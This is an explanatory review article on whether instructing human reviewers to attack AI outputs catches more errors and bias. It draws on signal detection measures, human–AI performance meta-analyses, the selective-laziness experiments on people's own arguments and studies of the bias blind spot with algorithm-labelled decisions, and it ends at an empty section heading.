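# Adversarial human review of AI outputs: does it catch more errors and bias?

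## What adversarial review is and how its success is measured

In adversarial review of artificial intelligence (AI) outputs, a person reads a chatbot's report, a model's recommendation or a piece of generated code to find faults or build the case against it. In standard review, the person assesses the output, corrects it where necessary and approves it, with no instruction to attack it. Groups were using a similar method long before AI when they appointed devil's advocates, members who argue against a position whatever they believe. Whether the method works on AI outputs is an open question. Reviewers who attack an output may catch more errors and bias, but they may also reject more sound work.

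Suppose a company asks an AI model whether to start selling electric cargo bikes in Spain, and the model produces an eight-page market analysis that recommends going ahead. The company asks one analyst to check the document and decide whether it can go to the board. She corrects a date, finds the reasoning plausible and approves it. The company asks a colleague of hers to assume the analysis is flawed and write the strongest case against it. He looks up the source of the market-size figure and discovers that the figure covers all of Europe, a serious error that she missed. He also raises a false alarm by attacking the growth forecast, which is right. Which of them did the better job depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the company, and one document is too little to judge them by.

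Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which would give many people the same AI outputs, tell half of them to attack the outputs and the other half to review them as usual, and score both groups. The evidence comes instead from experiments that each test part of the question and measure success differently.

### Where people review AI output

Some review happens while developers are still training a system. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement that safety researchers have in mind, in which a weaker but trustworthy judge, such as a person, evaluates the system's output and gives feedback meant to improve its behavior. An evaluator's mistakes do lasting damage here, because if people approve persuasive wrong answers, the feedback rewards the system for producing them.

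Other review happens before anyone acts on an output. For example, when a defendant never answers a lawsuit, the court may grant a default judgment, but someone still has to check that the claimant's papers meet each legal requirement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on people who did this checking while seeing an AI system's recommendations.

Human oversight is a core component of the European Union's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* They see no easy way to find out whether an organisation's oversight works. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments in every setting where people oversee AI would take large resources. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect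 on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

### Automation bias, confirmation bias and reliance

Automation bias and confirmation bias explain why a standard review might let errors through. Automation bias, in the definition that Recchia and colleagues take from earlier work, is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to disregard or undervalue the rest. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias when a reviewer reads the AI's answer first, trusts it because a capable system produced it, and then undervalues evidence that contradicts it.

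Telling reviewers to attack the output goes against both habits, because it asks them to look for faults. It could also reverse the direction of confirmation bias, since a reviewer who expects a fault may read an ambiguous sentence as one.

How far people defer to a machine depends partly on the kind of error it makes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports a preregistered experiment in which education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score attached. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, and was labelled as a human's or an AI's. When it was too harsh, the gap between the expert's revised mark and the objective rating was 22% larger under the AI label. When it was too lenient, there was no statistically significant difference between the labels. A reviewer's automation bias on one kind of error is therefore a poor guide to the same reviewer's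 behaviour on another.

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) traces these ideas to Parasuraman and Riley's work on the misuse and disuse of automation. It also cites a systematic review in which under-reliance was more common, though context mattered a great deal. In settings where people already reject too much good advice, adversarial review could make them reject more by telling them to look for faults. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, stresses that both failings make human–AI teams perform worse. It adds that over-reliance is often rational, because checking takes effort and a busy person may judge that it is not worth it.

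In the study of default judgments, the researchers counted following an incorrect AI recommendation as over-reliance only if unassisted people got the same requirement right. This excluded mistakes that people would have made without help. By this measure, users followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from adopting its correct recommendations than they lost from following the wrong ones.

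Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and argue that the usual definitions can contradict each other. When a team beats the human alone but loses to the AI alone, the human seems to have relied on the AI too little, since copying it would have scored higher. Yet when researchers count the errors in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance. To avoid this contradiction, Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person then goes with the AI. A person over-relies if that probability is higher than a rational decision-maker's would be with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

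The definition divides a person's losses into two kinds. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases, even if the overall frequency is right. Most measures of review come from an older theory that makes much the same division.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how an observer distinguishes signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The paper covers both inaccurate and unfair outputs, so the same measures work for errors and bias. These measures require knowing which outputs are wrong, which is one reason many experiments use planted errors, mistakes that researchers insert on purpose.

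A reviewer looks at an output and either flags it or accepts it. Two rates describe the results:

- The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong.

We can model a reviewer as feeling some degree of suspicion about every output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some errors arouse less than some correct outputs. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. It is the distance between the two groups' average suspicion, in standard deviations. The *criterion* (c) is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging an output.

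*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on visual perception, gives the standard formula for sensitivity, and the criterion follows from the same two ingredients:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formulas assume that the reviewer's suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs. A c of zero is neutral, a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily.

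Changing the criterion moves both rates in the same direction. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* describes this for family doctors deciding which patients to refer for suspected cancer. A doctor who lowers the criterion, with no change in their ability to recognise cancer, refers more of the patients who need referral and more of those who do not.

Automation bias can show up as a shift in criterion. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people compared pairs of faces after learning whether an algorithm had judged them to be the same person. The algorithm's verdict shifted the reviewers' criterion by 0.45 in a study where they did not know its accuracy. In another study, the researchers disclosed the accuracy, and the shift was 0.25 for an algorithm that was right 95% of the time and 0.16 for one that was right 65% of the time.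 The drop from 0.45 is only suggestive because it compares separate studies.

A count of caught errors cannot distinguish a more discerning reviewer from a more suspicious one, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with five AI models that repeatedly judged 19 restaurant-recommendation tasks, producing 4,551 usable judgments. Each recommendation was either correct or contained a planted error. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how carefully the assistant had checked its own work. The share of planted errors caught barely changed, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most elaborate one. In the most susceptible model, however, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Judged only by caught errors, that model would have seemed nearly perfect throughout.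 These figures are weak evidence about human reviewers, because the study tested only AI models and the evidence of each error was always on the screen. But a count of caught errors would also fail to show how often human reviewers reject correct work.

Overall accuracy is not a sufficient measure either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when people use AI advice, neither their accuracy nor their rate of agreement with the AI shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence they require.

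### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A standard reviewer has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, while an adversarial reviewer has rates of 70% and 20%. A missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 12 | 6 |
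| Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 78 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 64 | 46 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The adversarial reviewer catches six more errors than the standard reviewer but raises twelve more false alarms, and so gives six fewer correct verdicts. Counting correct verdicts treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, the adversarial reviewer does better, with a weighted error total of 6 × 5 + 16 = 46 compared with 12 × 5 + 4 = 64 for the standard reviewer.

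The two reviewers have almost equal sensitivity, so the adversarial reviewer is no better at telling errors from correct outputs. The whole difference lies in the criterion, or how readily each reviewer flags an output. If the standard reviewer had flagged more readily, up to a false-alarm rate of 20%, the hit rate would have risen to about 71% without an adversarial stance. A reviewer who caught 70% of the errors with false alarms on only 5% of the correct outputs would discern better, with a d′ of about 2.17 and a cost of 34. A person who flagged 70% of the outputs at random would also be expected to catch 14 errors, but would reject 56 good outputs.

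One simple way to compare reviewers is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives a score that medical statisticians call Youden's index. The standard reviewer scores 35 points and the adversarial one 50, which makes the adversarial reviewer look much more perceptive. However, *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the index contains a hidden assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that this assumption changes with the share of outputs that are wrong. If 20% are wrong, the index treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm; if 5% are wrong, it treats a miss as nineteen times as bad. The note recommends that researchers state the ratio they are assuming.

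### When the adversarial stance pays

The expected cost of a reviewer follows from four quantities. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, r the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The cost per output, in units of one false alarm, is then

r × p × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × F

The formula is general. For example, *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests* uses it to choose the cut-off for a tuberculosis test in cattle.

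Moving from standard to adversarial review raises H and raises F. The higher hit rate saves r × p × (extra hit rate). The higher false-alarm rate costs (1 − p) × (extra false-alarm rate). The adversarial stance pays when the saving is larger than the cost, and dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by r × (extra hit rate) gives the break-even condition:

p / (1 − p) > (extra false-alarm rate) / (r × extra hit rate)

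*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a paper on machine classifiers, gives the same result geometrically. On a graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on the share of each class and the costs of the errors.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.15 / (5 × 0.30) = 0.10, which corresponds to a p of about 9%. The adversarial reviewer has the lower cost only when the share of wrong outputs is above that. At 5%, a hundred outputs contain 5 errors. The standard reviewer misses 3 of them and raises 4.75 false alarms on average, for a cost of 19.75. The adversarial reviewer misses 1.5 and raises 19, for a cost of 26.5. Accepting every output unread would cost 25, so at this error rate adversarial review is worse than no review, even without counting the reviewer's time.

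Whether the adversarial reviewer is worth having depends as much on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm as on how many outputs are wrong. If a miss did no more harm than a false alarm, the reviewer would be worth having only when more than a third of the outputs were wrong. If 20% were wrong, a miss would have to do more than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

The best criterion depends on the share of signals (here, wrong outputs), the observer's sensitivity and the cost ratio, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.38 and a cost ratio of five, the best c is about −0.16 when 20% of outputs are wrong, which is even more suspicious than the adversarial reviewer's 0.16. When 5% are wrong, it is about 0.97, almost exactly the standard reviewer's criterion. The case for general suspicion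 therefore weakens as AI models make fewer mistakes, unless missing the remaining mistakes does more harm or suspicion also improves sensitivity.

The calculation holds H and F fixed while p changes, but in people they tend to change with p. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* discusses the prevalence effect, in which observers shift their criterion and miss more targets when targets are rare. Most remedies tried in the laboratory failed, although an initial burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help. An instruction to look for faults might counteract the effect, but it might also wear off after fifty clean outputs in a row. Neither the formula nor a study in which half of the outputs contain planted errors can show whether the instruction would keep working when errors are rare.

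### How people and AI perform together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest conventional summary of how people perform when they work with AI. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations performed better than humans alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

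The average combines two opposite results. When the human alone was better than the AI, the combination did better still, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-workers that used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by copying it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

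In over 95% of the systems in this pool, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, which is close to standard review. The results are still a warning for adversarial review. The model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. In that model, a neutral attitude to the advice is best when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, and leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the AI is more accurate. Telling a weak reviewer to challenge a strong system encourages rejection instead, which could be justified only if missed errors were very harmful or the reviewer became better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

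The experiments from 2020 to 2023 mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They found the same pattern, with human-AI combinations beating humans alone by 0.53 but falling short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall rests on only 171 effect sizes, since few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents did the searching, screening and extraction, and the researchers themselves audited 30 papers at each step. These figures therefore deserve more caution than those of 2024, though they are more credible because the two analyses agree despite sharing almost no studies.

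Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone with such feedback (0.12) and slightly worse without it (−0.17), but neither figure was credibly different from zero. The contrast was clearer where the AI also gave explanations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Still, the idea fits the theory of criteria well, because a reviewer who never finds out which flags were justified can't tell whether to flag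 more or less.

Many of the pooled experiments scored performance by overall accuracy. By that measure, the adversarial reviewer in the worked example would have counted as a failure, with 78 correct verdicts against 84. In the preprint of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues name radiology and bail decisions as fields where a rare error can be extremely harmful. Including a human may be worthwhile if that reduces the number of such errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. The researchers suggest scores that include the expected harm from each kind of mistake.

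## Rejecting one's own argument when it seems to be someone else's

People who review an AI's output have often written the prompt, edited the draft or already decided to use the result. If they judge reasoning more leniently when they see it as their own, they may miss errors they would have caught in a stranger's work. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested for this leniency in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015). In two experiments that did not involve AI, they tricked people into judging their own arguments as if somebody else had written them.

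### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 237 people living in the United States solved five short logic problems online and explained each answer. *Argumentation and human reason* (Mercier, 2019) gives one of the problems. A fruit and vegetable shop sells apples among other things, and none of the apples are organic. Participants were asked what follows for certain about the fruit in the shop, and could answer that all of it is organic, that none is, that some is, that some is not, or that nothing certain follows. The right answer is that some of the fruit is not organic, because apples are fruit. A person who chose the last option might argue that "there is not enough information to conclude about all the fruits in this shop".

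The participants then saw the five problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answers. On four problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the other person's argument. On the other problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and replaced the participant's earlier answer with one they had never given. The substituted answer was correct if the participant had been wrong, and was the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right. Participants who rejected their own argument did so by keeping the substituted answer.

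The second experiment, with 174 people, added a stage at the start in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote, which showed how they treated their own reasoning when they knew it was theirs. The switch followed as before.

At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed it. The table gives the results for those who had not. Rejecting an argument for a wrong answer is a hit, and rejecting an argument for a right answer is a false alarm. Sensitivity and criterion are calculated from the counts in the paper.

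| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed the switch | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong (hit rate) | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right (false-alarm rate) | 41% | 43% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Correct answers before the switch | 41% | 43% |
| Correct answers after the switch | 62% | 64% |

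### Better judgment or more suspicion

The overall rejection rate is weak evidence of careful thought, because someone who distrusts strangers, or who sticks to any answer labeled as their own, would reject good and bad arguments equally often and have a sensitivity of zero. The participants rejected arguments for wrong answers about 25 percentage points more often than arguments for right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

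They had shown no such ability when they knew the arguments were theirs. While writing arguments in the second experiment, the people who later missed the switch abandoned 20% of their wrong intuitive answers on that problem and 24% of their right ones, a sensitivity of about −0.1. Among all participants, the figures were 17% and 13%, which did not differ significantly. (The paper's discussion gives 5% instead of the 17% in its results section.) Disguising the argument was therefore associated with both higher sensitivity and more rejection, unlike the adversarial stance in the earlier worked example.

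The improvement was still modest. Participants rejected more than 40% of their own correct arguments, and their sensitivity was less than half that of the two invented reviewers. The samples are also small, so the true gap between the two rejection rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to more than 40 points.

The rise in correct answers overstates what scrutiny achieved. Most participants who missed the switch had answered wrongly, and the researchers had presented the correct answer to them as their own, so keeping it would have raised their scores. A group that rejected the same share of arguments at random would have reached about 51% correct in either experiment. A little under half of the gain therefore comes from the switch, and the rest from people rejecting bad arguments more often than good ones.

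The design also lacked a group that saw its own argument, correctly labelled as its own, next to the same rival answer. Participants who saw their argument disguised also had a specific alternative in front of them and believed they had chosen it, so more changed than the argument's apparent source. One of the two answers on the switched problem was always correct, whereas a person reading an AI's market analysis usually has no correct version to compare it with and may find errors harder to recognise.

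### The people who noticed

The main objection is that the main analysis excludes participants who said they had noticed the switch, who made up 53% of the first experiment and 46% of the second. The researchers left them out because people who recognise their own argument can't judge it as a stranger's. Those who noticed tended to be the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the switched problem correctly reported noticing, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in a *Discover* post also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

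Trouche and colleagues reply that their count of people who noticed is probably too high. Of the people counted as noticing, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem had changed. Some of the rest may have claimed to notice only after hearing about the trick, whereas someone who had noticed would have had little reason to deny it. The researchers also tested whether participants kept quiet for fear of losing their payment, by reassuring half of them in the second experiment that they would not lose it, and found that this made no difference.

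This reply makes it likely that the people in the analysis really were fooled, but they may not be typical. In the paper's experiments, the other participants also improved when they saw a stranger's argument and, on most of the unswitched problems, rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. So better reasoners can evaluate other people's arguments, but the experiments do not show whether they are lax about their own.

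Inattention in the final stage cannot explain the results either, because participants who were not reading would have rejected good and bad arguments alike. Inattention earlier on is harder to rule out. Participants earned 70 cents for a ten-minute task, and some may have written careless arguments that they would have rejected on a second look, no matter whose they were said to be. The second experiment is some evidence against this, because participants took a second look when they wrote their arguments and their answers did not improve.

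No independent replication seems to have appeared, and the closest follow-up comes from the same team. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw another person's estimates. On one or two questions, the researchers presented the participant's own estimate as the other person's and a different number as the participant's. Participants who missed the switch moved only 22% to 39% of the way towards their real estimate, compared with the 50% expected if they had given both numbers equal weight. They favoured the number they believed was theirs, even when answering quickly.

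The follow-up supports the idea that people judge something differently when it is labelled as their own, but it weakens the case that the 56% and 58% figures reflect scrutiny. People held on to a number falsely attributed to them even though there was no argument to scrutinise, so some of the rejections in the reasoning experiments may have come from the same habit of favouring whatever is labelled as one's own. The follow-up provides no evidence on whether people distinguish good arguments from bad ones more accurately when they think the arguments are someone else's. That claim still rests on the two original experiments.

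### Why people might be strict with others and lax with themselves

Trouche and colleagues call the pattern selective laziness and explain it with the argumentative theory of reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people. Psychologists had more commonly seen reasoning as a way for individuals to correct their own mistaken intuitions.

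Mercier argues in *The Argumentative Theory* that people produce one-sided arguments because a speaker who wants to convince somebody gains little from looking for arguments against their own side. These arguments are also often weak, because preparing for every possible objection is more work than waiting to hear which one comes up. In Mercier's example, Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. When his partner Sarah objects that it would lengthen hers, he can answer that she travels to work only twice a week. As the listener, Sarah loses out if she accepts a bad argument or dismisses a good one, so the theory predicts that people judge others' arguments strictly but still recognise strong ones.

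De Neys (2011) disputes this picture of solitary reasoning in *The freak in all of us*. He argues that people at least try to follow logical norms in classic reasoning tasks where there is nobody to persuade, even though they often fail. He objects to the theory's account of what reasoning is for, and the experimental results could stand without that account. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, writing in NHPR's *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning* (2016), sets the theory aside and draws a more modest lesson, that people should examine their own arguments as carefully as other people's.

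The role of disagreement is the part of the theory that matters most for reviewers. According to Trouche and colleagues, people examine an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, even if somebody else wrote it. The paper cites earlier research in which people were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they agreed with the conclusion. In the switched problems, the disguised argument always supported an answer that the participant seemed to have rejected, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of thinking "this is not mine" from the effect of thinking "this is wrong".

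### Whether an AI's output counts as one's own

If disagreement matters more than authorship, people won't automatically judge an AI's output more strictly because they didn't write it. A manager who already wants to sell cargo bikes in Spain has little reason to examine an AI's argument for doing so. Adversarial review would give her only an assigned reason to disagree, whereas the participants in the experiments believed that they had chosen the opposing answer themselves.

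The theory also gives some reason for caution about having a reviewer attack a document alone. Mercier argues that people who reject an argument then produce objections to it, and that they can become more convinced of their original view if nobody answers those objections. A reviewer who builds a case against a sound AI report might similarly, and wrongly, convince himself that it is flawed.

Evidence on whether the source matters is mixed. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluation. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people rated the credibility of health dialogues that were all AI-generated. The average rating was 4.11 among those who recognised that AI was involved and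 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human. Because these readers formed their own beliefs about the source, the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned the labels. The education experts in the previous section did respond to an assigned AI label, at least when the score attached to it was too harsh.

Many users help to produce the AI's output, and the more they contribute, the more they feel that the result is theirs. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), average ownership scores for stories rose from 1.80 with the shortest prompts to 4.57 with the longest, compared with 6.29 for people who wrote without AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded an average of 44.6% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked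 without AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) found in an exploratory survey that people disowned work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions, but felt it was theirs when they had led, iterated or rewritten.

Checking an output may create a sense of ownership. One student interviewed for *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024) said that part of their sense of ownership came from being able to vet ChatGPT's information, and that they would feel almost none if the system were always right. If this is common, a user who has corrected a draft several times may be a poor choice for its final review.

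People can also forget that an idea came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. About a week later, the participants had to say where each idea had come from. When they had done everything themselves, they were right 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right only 37.7% of the time, usually claiming the AI's idea as their own. When the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence, they were right 79.3% of the time. A user who rewords an AI's suggestion might therefore mistake it for their own a week later and, like Trouche's participants when they wrote their arguments, not see it as somebody else's reasoning that needs checking. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people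 who misremember AI content as their own might trust a document more than they should, but did not test this.

None of these studies measured whether people who felt that the work was theirs missed more of its errors, and no experiment seems to settle the question. Ownership could help, since someone who has rewritten a document knows it better and may care more about getting it right. A suitable test would randomly assign some people to prompt for and edit an AI output and others to receive it finished, then have everyone review the same output with planted errors. It would need to record false alarms as well as errors caught, and to vary whether reviewers agreed with the conclusion beforehand. Without that variation, the test could not show whether a company should look for a reviewer who had no part in producing the output or one who doubts its conclusion.

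## Seeing bias in an algorithm's decisions and missing it in one's own

The switched arguments in the previous section contained logical errors that a careful reader could find in the text. Social bias, such as a preference for white applicants over Black ones, is harder to find because each decision can look reasonable by itself and still belong to an unfair pattern. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) studied this bias similarly, by showing people their own decisions, sometimes labelled as an algorithm's, and asking how much bias had influenced those decisions.

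### The Airbnb experiment

Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first of the nine experiments. Participants read invented Airbnb listings and rated how likely they were to rent each one. Each listing gave a few details, including the average star rating and the host's name. The researchers had given some hosts distinctively African American names and others distinctively white names, so the name had no bearing on the quality of the home.

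The researchers then told participants about research on how a host's race might bias such ratings. Finally, participants saw a set of ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. They saw one of four versions:

- their own ratings, labelled as their own
- their own ratings, labelled as an algorithm's
- their own ratings, labelled as another person's
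- the ratings of a real algorithm, based on the participant's preferences

Participants perceived more bias when they believed that an algorithm or another person had produced the ratings. The comparison between the first two versions is the most informative because only the label differed. With the real algorithm, the ratings could differ too, so participants might have seen more bias because the ratings were more biased. Unlike the switched-argument experiments, this one had some people judge their own work under its true label, which makes it much easier to attribute the difference to the label.

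### What the other experiments added

The nine experiments involved more than 6,000 people. Some used profiles of ride-hailing drivers, with photographs that revealed their age, gender and attractiveness. The result was the same for each of these attributes and for race. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge adds that it held even for participants in the disadvantaged group, such as those who identified as women or as Black.

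Participants might have recognised the bias in their own ratings but not wanted to admit it. To test this, the researchers offered a cash bonus to participants whose judgment of bias matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions, so anyone who hid a bias that others would spot stood to lose money. Participants still saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own. This makes it less likely that they were just unwilling to admit bias, but because the bonus rewarded agreement, two people who both imagined a bias would also have earned it.

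Participants saw as much bias in the decisions of algorithms trained on their own choices as in the decisions of other participants, or of algorithms trained on those other participants' choices. They were more lenient only towards their own decisions. If the same holds for reviewers, they will be about as alert to bias in an AI's output as in a colleague's work, and knowing that the output came from an AI will not make them more alert.

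The label made people see more influence only from illegitimate attributes, such as race. They were equally likely to see the effect of star ratings, a sensible reason for choosing a home, in their own decisions and in the algorithm's. If people had a general feeling that algorithms follow their inputs mechanically, the label would have made them see more influence from star ratings too.

In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had just evaluated. Everyone saw their own ratings, labeled as coming from either themselves or an algorithm that had learned from their choices. Participants made corrections more often when the ratings were labeled as the algorithm's, which left those ratings less biased. This is the most useful finding for reviewers because it shows how people changed the decisions as well as what they thought of them.

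### Judging oneself by intentions and others by outcomes

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in other people's judgments than in one's own. Pronin, Lin and Ross first described it in 2002. They asked people to read short descriptions of common biases and rate how susceptible they and others were to each, and people rated themselves as less susceptible. Professional training does not seem to remove the tendency. Forensic examiners surveyed by Kukucka and colleagues in 2017 regarded bias as a problem for other examiners but saw much less of it in their own judgments.

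Morewedge attributes the blind spot to the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. Someone who has invited only men to speak on a panel remembers choosing them but does not remember thinking about gender, so she concludes that gender played no part. An audience member cannot see her thoughts and judges by the result, a panel made up only of men. The organiser's memory is poor evidence because bias often works through quick associations that she never notices. People cannot see an algorithm's workings either, so they judge it by its results too.

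Being unable to see other people's thoughts explains only part of the blind spot. In 2007, Pronin and Kugler found that it persisted even when observers had access to the thoughts of the person they were judging. People gave weight to their own introspection but not to other people's. They stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after learning how much of judgment happens outside awareness. Reviewers might therefore judge an AI model less leniently than themselves even when it describes its reasoning as fair, but neither Pronin and Kugler nor Celiktutan and colleagues tested this.

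People also have a motive for missing their own bias. Morewedge told Advanced Science News, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), that most people do not want race to affect their ratings, so the idea that it did is threatening. The star-rating result fits both this explanation and the one about introspection, because people find it harmless to admit that they prefer five-star homes and can also remember thinking about the stars. Celiktutan and colleagues conclude that both kinds of process contribute.

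A company can try to reduce the blind spot by showing people a summary of their past decisions. This should help a lot if poor evidence is the main problem, but less if the threat is, because people will then look for excuses. Participants in these experiments saw summaries of their ratings and still judged the ratings more leniently when they were presented as their own. Morewedge accepts that self-protection remains a barrier even when people see the pattern in their decisions.

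### Bias that appears only in the totals

According to Boston University, Amazon tested an algorithm for sorting job applications in 2015 and soon scrapped it. The algorithm had favoured résumés that seemed to come from men. Morewedge takes this as a sign that Amazon's managers had been biased, and notes that only 39% of the workforce were women. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because it doesn't show how many women applied or how qualified they were. But according to Advanced Science News, Amazon had not quantified the gender bias in its hiring until it tested the algorithm.

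Morewedge argues more broadly that bias is hard to prove in a single hiring decision and easier to see across many. Suppose an AI model reads applications from 50 men and 50 equally qualified women and shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A reviewer who examines the 30 rejected women one at a time may find a defensible reason for each rejection, since 20 men were rejected too. The totals show the gap but don't prove bias, because a model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large in about one batch in twenty. With only five men and five women, a shortlist of three men and two women would be almost no evidence of bias.

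Telling the reviewer to attack each rejection would not solve this. He would raise more objections to rejections of both men and women, but he would still lack the comparison that shows the bias. For this kind of fault, what the reviewer looks at may matter more than how suspicious he is. Participants in the Airbnb experiment had help, since they saw a set of ratings together and knew which attribute to check.

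### Whether people who see more bias are detecting it

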